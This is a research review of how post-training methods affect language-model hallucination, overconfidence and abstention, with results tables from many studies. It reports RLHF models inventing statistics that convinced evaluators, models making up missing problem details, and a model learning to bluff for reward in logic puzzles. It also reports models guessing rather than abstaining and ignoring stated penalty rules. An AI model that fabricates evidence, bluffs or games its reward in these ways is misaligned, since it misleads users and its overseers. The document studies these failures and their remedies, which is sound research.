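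Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean a larger calibration error. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six sets of questions, each with two ways of prompting). On school mathematics problems, when the model wrote out its reasoning, the error fell from 44 points to 26. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74% in the same comparison, enough to explain nearly all of the drop in error. The figures are consistent with a model that was almost always certain before and after PPO but was right more often afterwards.

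One of the team's two remedies corrects the reward during training:

reward = q + 2(q − m)(c − 0.5)

Here q is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence line, m is a running average of these scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point below average loses another point if the model claims full confidence, but gains a point if it claims zero confidence. When Llama 3 answered the common-sense questions without written reasoning, its calibration error was 17.3 points after ordinary PPO and 4.6 with this correction, at about the same accuracy. The correction still relies on the reward model's score as a sign of quality, so it offers little protection when people prefer a false answer.

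### Convincing people without being right more often

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on human judges directly. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They also trained a coding model of similar size to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, each program earned one point if it passed its two simplest tests. This reward imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

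The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These evaluators judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
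|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the difficulty of the errors doesn't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

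The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

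The model fabricated evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the fabricated evidence was more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, for example, the model invented statistics to support its choice, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs also became harder to catch. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of them.

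The Chatbot Arena result is more relevant to ordinary RLHF than the programming result, because developers commonly use such preferences, whereas the programming reward covered only two simple tests. But both models were small, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors.

### Open models before and after post-training

Developers of open models often publish both the pretrained and the finished version, so outsiders can compare them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five such pairs on about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They called an answer confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%.

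| Model | Right before → after | Confident errors before → after | Wrong, as a share of confident answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

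Before post-training, less than 4% of confident answers were wrong, about what we would expect at a confidence of 95% or more. Afterwards, between a tenth and a quarter were wrong. Confident errors were most common for subjects of moderate to low popularity. The drop in correct answers is harder to interpret, because responses are scored by whether they contain the correct name, so an abstention would count as wrong.

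Asking the same question again often doesn't expose these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the finished models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. A method that flags answers when repeated samples differ in meaning worked fairly well on the pretrained models but hardly better than chance on the finished ones.

Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models with the plain prompts they had used for the pretrained versions. An earlier Llama 3 model made 18 confident errors before post-training. After post-training, it made 637 in chat format and 108 with the plain prompt. The team attributes most of the increase to changes in the model's parameters, but by these counts, only about 15% of it remained for Llama without the chat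 format, 34% for Qwen and 51% for Mistral. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research that may help explain this, which found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user.

The five comparisons cover all of post-training, not just preference training. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues tracked a Llama 3.1 model whose intermediate versions are all public. Fine-tuning on examples concentrated probability on fewer answers, and DPO then widened the top answer's lead, including when that answer was false. The last stage was reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after reasoning-focused training, a related method. Limiting how far DPO can widen the top answer's lead reduced Mistral's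 confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO.

The results suggest that preference training works best on falsehoods that raters can recognise. Raters can compare a summary with its source, and they can easily look up many popular misconceptions. Both kinds of error became less common, though partly because of fine-tuning on examples. There is no comparable evidence that models invent fewer facts about obscure subjects, and post-training made them much more confident in many of these inventions. Models also continued to invent evidence, which became harder for people to detect in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

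## Why grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing

Grading against an answer key gives no credit for a convincing false date, which a human judge might accept. But if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise a model's score. Most of the best-known tests of language models score answers this way, and so does the simplest kind of reward in reasoning-focused reinforcement learning.

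### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Under accuracy-only grading, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when grading counts only accuracy, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, provided the question has a finite list of plausible answers and at least one of them earns the point. Whatever the model believes, it must give at least one answer on the list a chance above zero of being correct, while abstaining scores zero. The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not whether real models behave that way.

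Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still scores zero. The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Some school exams also penalize wrong answers. Before 2016, the American SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That puts the threshold at 0.25/1.25, or 20%, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. But *Paper close reading*, a LessWrong post about the preprint version of the work, points out that a student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of being right and did better to guess.

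An examiner can create the same incentive by giving t = L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and zero for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts them to the penalty scale, so the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and an error change from 1, t and 0 to 1, 0 and −L. On both scales, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above t.

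### Eight attempts at one question

GRPO updates the model according to this incentive. Suppose that, of eight rollouts on a question, two are right, three are wrong and three are abstentions. The table shows the advantage of each kind of rollout under three scoring rules.

| Penalty for an error | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
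| 1 | −0.125 | 0.78 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 |
| 3 | −0.875 | 1.69 | +1.11 | −1.26 | +0.52 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the five rollouts that gave an answer have an average advantage of +0.35, because two of them were right, while each abstention has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore shifts the model from abstaining towards answering, even though three of its five answers were wrong.

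With a penalty of 1, abstaining has an advantage of +0.16 and answering averages −0.10, because only 40% of the model's answers were right, below the 50% threshold. If three of the five answers had been right, the signs would be reversed and training would favour answering. This works without the model stating its confidence, since the reward depends on how often its answers to the question are right.

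Giving half a point for abstaining and nothing for errors would produce the same advantages as a penalty of 1 for errors, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. But as Goldberg pointed out, neither rule can reinforce abstention if the model never abstains.

### Selection by leaderboards and training by rewards

Accuracy-only grading could encourage guessing in two ways. Developers who use benchmark scores to choose training methods and finished models may end up with models that guess. The rewards used in training may also directly reinforce guessing. Many accounts merge the two. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, says that benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models all penalise abstention.

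Kalai's team has described the problem as one of evaluation and as one of training. OpenAI's summary of *Why language models hallucinate* states that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but mostly measure performance in a way that encourages guessing. Santosh Vempala, a member of the team, said in a talk on the paper that post-training penalises "I don't know" as badly as errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes between the effect of training rewards, the selection of models by their scores, and a company's decision about how its product should behave. The first two can overlap because some benchmarks, such as the school mathematics set GSM8K, also supply training questions.

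There is good evidence that leaderboards favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Nine of the ten gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, for instance, a model that submits a faulty fix scores the same as one that says it couldn't find a fix.

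The tenth, WildBench, uses models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one with a made-up answer.

The incentive to guess matters less for some of these tests than for others. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and a model rarely has a reason to abstain from that. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

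Tests of two OpenAI models show how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
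| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many false answers. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −56.2. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. It attempted about 62% more of the questions than before but got only about 6% more of them right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible. OpenAI's summary of *Why language models hallucinate* shows the same pattern, with somewhat different figures from an earlier run, including a 52% abstention rate for GPT-5-mini.

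Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, the two models that abstained most took the top two places. A program that always abstained would have scored higher than all eight at either penalty.

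These results show that accuracy scores can rank a guessing model above a more careful one, but not that a developer chose a model for that reason. Kalai and colleagues note that developers report many of the same benchmarks when they release models, and that scores influence choices throughout development. This makes such a choice plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

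The evidence about training rewards is more direct. In the GRPO example, an accuracy-only reward pushes the model away from abstaining when a group contains both right answers and abstentions. Experiments that change the reward support this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising or lowering the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

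Ravikumar also cites a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made a model more likely to call tools it didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the model having learned to always produce an answer. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the training may have changed other behaviors too.

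An accuracy-only reward can't explain all the guessing that remains after post-training. *Paper close reading* suggests that graders may also reward falsehoods that they mistake for facts. A higher penalty for errors wouldn't prevent this, because the grader would give the false answer full marks. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models to compare these causes. Their experiment was about how developers choose between methods.

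### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

Error penalties are an old idea, but researchers have usually applied them after the model answers, without telling it the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the rule in the prompt. For example, the instructions might be that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. If abstaining earns no credit, the instructions are to make a best guess.

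They give two reasons for stating the penalty in the prompt. First, developers are unlikely to agree on a single hidden penalty, because the right one depends on the use. A made-up meaning for an abbreviation may do little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. Second, a model that often guesses will do better than a cautious one if the hidden penalty is small, but worse if it is large. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can adjust how often it guesses and do well at every level.

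*Why language models hallucinate* proposes adding such rules to established benchmarks like SWE-bench instead of relying on separate hallucination tests. It cites a 2025 report that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on among AI researchers. It also argues that even a very good hallucination test would have little influence compared with the many established benchmarks that reward guessing.

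Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check on four frontier models to see how the scoring rule affects the case for using a method that reduces hallucination. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system kept the first answer if they agreed and replied "I don't know" otherwise. The researchers ran all 4,326 questions with and without a stated scoring rule, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

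Each cell below gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. With no penalty, the score equals accuracy.

| Model | Question only, no penalty | Question only, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
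| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the question alone, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models but also prevented many false answers. GPT-5's scores imply that its errors fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

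The check worked differently at zero penalty. The model had instructions never to abstain, so it compared its two answers and picked the better one. A developer could do the same with the plain question to improve accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a system which knows the scoring rule can adapt to it, not that abstaining can raise accuracy.

With a penalty of 1, the check improved all four scores even when the model saw only the question and not the rule. When the rule is stated, however, developers no longer have to give up accuracy on the standard test to do well on the penalised one.

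The models were also overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the prompt, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better to abstain on every question. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The published code, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2, while the article calls it GPT-5. The experiment cost about $2,779.

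### Objections to the argument and the remedy

Laboratories don't have to train on leaderboard scores, and they can already reward abstention. *Paper close reading* asks why leading closed models now hallucinate less, even as their benchmark scores rise, if post-training aims to maximise those scores. When its author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 the question about Kalai's birthday, both said they didn't know. DeepSeek's default chat model invented a date three times, but said it didn't know when given that option. The author also wonders whether developers could train models to guess only on multiple-choice tests.

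Kalai and colleagues accept that training has reduced hallucination, but argue that methods that do this are harder to adopt if they lower the main score. Ravikumar goes further and calls benchmark reform necessary. This claim rests on the conjecture that honesty training helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty but not when it is confident in a wrong answer. Ravikumar would withdraw the claim if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of abstention.

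Changing how benchmarks are scored might not help much with such answers either, since a model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will give it at any confidence threshold below 95%. Progress so far suggests that laboratories can reduce hallucination without changing the main benchmarks, though better scoring could give them more reason to reduce it. Some scores already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

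Another objection is that users almost never tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues agree that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. They compare tests with a stated rule to exams, where students know how the marking works and guess more freely than they would elsewhere. They add that a test with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model correctly judges how serious an error is, but the penalties would be hard to set. Their experiment didn't test whether a model that follows stated rules also behaves sensibly when no rule is given.

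Users may also dislike a model that often declines to answer. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the argument about incentives but warns that the solution would hurt user experience. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate on SimpleQA gives some idea of how often users might get no answer, although SimpleQA is much harder than everyday use. A company could set a low confidence threshold for casual questions and a higher one for medical advice, so the objection applies to particular thresholds more than to error penalties in general.

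The three categories of right, wrong and abstain are also crude, because a helpful reply may instead hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. *Why language models hallucinate* calls its own scheme a "false trichotomy", but argues that three categories at least leave room for "I don't know". It also warns that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as when a model says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

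Ravikumar limits the case for reform to questions with definite answers and treats longer replies as an open problem. Ravikumar also recommends reporting results at many thresholds, and separately for different groups of users. An average abstention rate can't show whether a model that abstains more on medical questions in Swahili does so because it knows less, which would be appropriate, or does so even when the questions are no harder for it.

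The most serious practical difficulty is that a model has to estimate its confidence accurately and then apply the stated threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly everything. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

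Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. This improved all ten models' results on Humanity's Last Exam when penalties were 10 or more. On a scale where always abstaining scores zero, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to just below zero. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. But none reached zero, partly because the stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

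A model that abstains more when the prompt states a rule may be reacting to the wording and not to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold slightly reduced abstention. One model version made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

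Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. The threshold still had little effect. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The four frontier models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues responded more to the threshold, so the failure may be less severe in stronger systems.

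A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did. Moon used questions with known answers to adjust the models' own estimates of whether their answers were right, and accepted an answer only if the adjusted estimate was above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than the "I abstain" line when the adjustment came from the same kinds of questions as the test. But when Moon made the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure facts in PopQA, the system did worse at a 75% threshold than one that always abstained.

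## The same models before and after reasoning-focused training

If accuracy-only rewards teach guessing, a model should abstain less after reasoning-focused reinforcement learning than before it. Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate this effect, so a cleaner test is to measure the same model before and after training.

### Mathematics problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran this test on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Two had only been pretrained, and two could already follow instructions. The models were trained with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, all meant to be solvable. The reward depended only on accuracy, although every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

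The team then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems from the UMWP collection, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions from the SelfAware set, such as where all aliens are located. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Eight of the twelve refusal rates after training were 1% or lower. But average refusal rates were at most about 20% before training, so the drop of more than 80% reported in the paper's abstract is relative to a low starting rate.

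One altered problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers. It gives the average of the remaining numbers but not where the list starts. A model trained in the standard way invented the missing information by assuming that the list had 18 numbers, then answered 37.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

Song and colleagues also tried replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering solvable problems, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the alterations sound. Only "I don't know" earned the point on an unanswerable problem, while abstaining on a solvable one still earned nothing.

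The table compares standard training with the mixed version. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems, which each model attempted eight times.

| Model | UMWP problems refused | SelfAware questions refused | School mathematics (GSM8K) right | AMC 2023 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
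| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models, with some loss of accuracy. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of its training data.

The models improved on SelfAware even though their training contained no factual questions, and Song and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The evidence is incomplete. All five of their tests with answerable questions were about mathematics, so the tests would not have revealed a model that refused nearly every factual question, and such a model would have scored just as well on SelfAware. Also, nobody knows the answers to the SelfAware questions, and refusing them is different from refusing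 to guess a birthday that is on record but that the model never learned.

A similar experiment with search agents, models that look up information before they answer, shows how large the downside of refusal can be. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports results for reinforcement learning with four different proportions of unanswerable questions, averaged over three benchmarks. The last column is what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals.

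| Unanswerable questions in training | Right | Refused | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% |

When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agents gave far fewer false answers but also about a third fewer correct ones. A 10% share, which was enough for three of the mathematics models, had only a small effect on the agents. So unanswerable training questions can restore refusals, but the right proportion depends on the model and the task.

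### One training stage at a time

Another way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning is to test the versions of a model that its developers saved after each stage of training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about the right drug dose for a dog. A model counts as abstaining if it points out the problem or asks for the missing detail.

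The table shows how often the models abstained when they should have, and how often they were right on answerable questions.

| Stage | 8B: abstained | 8B: right | 70B: abstained | 70B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RL with checkable answers | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

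Reinforcement learning lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. The direction fits the argument about accuracy-only rewards, but the drops are small, and the grading model's labels matched human labels only 88% of the time.

The best-known result from *AbstentionBench*, an average drop in abstention of 24% after training for reasoning, is much larger. This figure is in percentage points and comes from two other models. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 abstained in 46% of the cases where it should have, compared with 66% for the original. For s1.1, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 32B, the rate was 43%, compared with 71% for the original. Both models learned to reason by fine-tuning on written examples, not by reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show that training for reasoning can make models abstain less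 often when they should, but not what effect a reward for correct answers has.

When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, while its abstention on unanswerable problems stayed flat or fell. Its reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but it still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. At least part of the failure on these questions is therefore that models don't abstain even when they show signs of doubt.

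A different open model became more factual during the same kind of stage. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measures the share of supported claims in long factual answers from the public versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. That share was higher after reinforcement learning with checkable answers than after preference training. A simpler method, fine-tuning the pretrained model on answers matched to what it already knew, produced a higher share than any of the public versions. The reinforcement learning stage therefore doesn't always make a model less factual, though it may not be the best way to improve factuality.

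### Factual questions after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both

The most cited explanation for such differences is that results depend on which training stages a developer combines. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with related versions that don't reason at length, and scored both on SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

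| Training and reasoning model | SimpleQA right | TriviaQA right |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning, then RL** | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| **RL only** | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
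| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| **Fine-tuning only** | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models that had both stages improved on both tests. Accuracy mostly fell in models that had only one stage. Calibration was measured in four models by how often ten answers to the same question agreed, and it followed the same pattern. Calibration error fell from 14.6 points to 12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages, but rose for the other three, including from 11 points to 18.3 for Qwen3-14B.

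The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each training stage, because Yao and colleagues used already released models that differed in data, rewards and amount of training. They acknowledge this limitation. Some of the pairs are also loose matches. Both Qwen3-32B results come from one model, with its reasoning switched off and on, and DeepSeek-R1 was compared with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 because the pretrained version was too expensive to run. The closest match is between two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with only reinforcement learning and the other with only fine-tuning. Both lost accuracy on both tests, but the study included no model that started from Qwen2.5-32B and went through both stages.

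Accuracy can also fall without hallucination increasing. Some of the models got stuck repeating one line of thought until they ran out of space and gave no answer, which is a failure but doesn't give the user false information. Yao and colleagues count this repetition as a cause of hallucination, though. It appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong SimpleQA responses and 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's.

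As further evidence, Yao and colleagues report that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity became worse at predicting correct answers after incomplete training. But nine of the ten figures they give for the classifier are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so they are probably not a separate measurement.

Researchers disagree about whether adding a fine-tuning stage solves the problem. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast the two positions and describe the question as still under debate.

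### Learning to reason about missing images

Researchers can run another controlled test on models that answer questions about pictures by removing the picture. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank or random image, or removed the text of the problem. The reward still depended on the final answer, so a model that made up a diagram's contents and happened to get the right answer earned the same reward as one that used a real diagram.

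The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of visual mathematics with their images intact.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

For the larger model, training without usable images worked about as well as normal training. Zhang and colleagues infer that this kind of reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning the language model can already do, and may make little use of the images. The 7B model's average accuracy on the same benchmarks with blank images also rose after normal training, from 29.2% to 30.7%.

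The experiment shows that an answer check can reward invented visual details. It doesn't show that hallucination increased, because the team measured accuracy and not how often the models described things that weren't there. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* studies whether models go on to memorise falsehoods they produce during training. For image models, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) changes the reward to penalise hallucinations that are hard to verify. Without that penalty, all three models in the study did worse on every reported measure.

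### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, 4.7 percentage points more than DeepSeek-V3. If V3's rate of declining to answer was more than 4.7 points higher than R1's, then R1 also gave more false answers. Yao and colleagues don't report abstentions separately, so their results can't rule this out. A model could therefore improve on their test and still make fewer of the refusals that Song and colleagues measured.

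The training task also matters. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions improved recall in Ma and Hewitt's experiment, but most of the training in this section used mathematics, which does little to reward factual recall. If every training problem is solvable, a model can also receive the maximum reward without checking whether a question has an answer.

The starting model can decide the outcome even when the reward stays the same. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model earned a payment b for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a proof. It earned a larger payment r for saying that it doesn't follow, but only if it also listed everything that does follow and the list passed a check. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the unproved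 claim is a bluff that always pays. If the model's lists pass with probability p, the honest answer pays better on average when

p × r > b

The model's lists initially passed 66% of the time (p), and the researchers set the rewards r and b so that p × r was 0.92 times b. After 160 training steps, the model gave the honest answer on only 20% to 47% of these puzzles in three runs. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a version of the model first trained with a reward only for valid proofs and lists, which had raised p to 77%. With the same r and b, that version kept giving the honest answer at least 67% of the time in all three runs.

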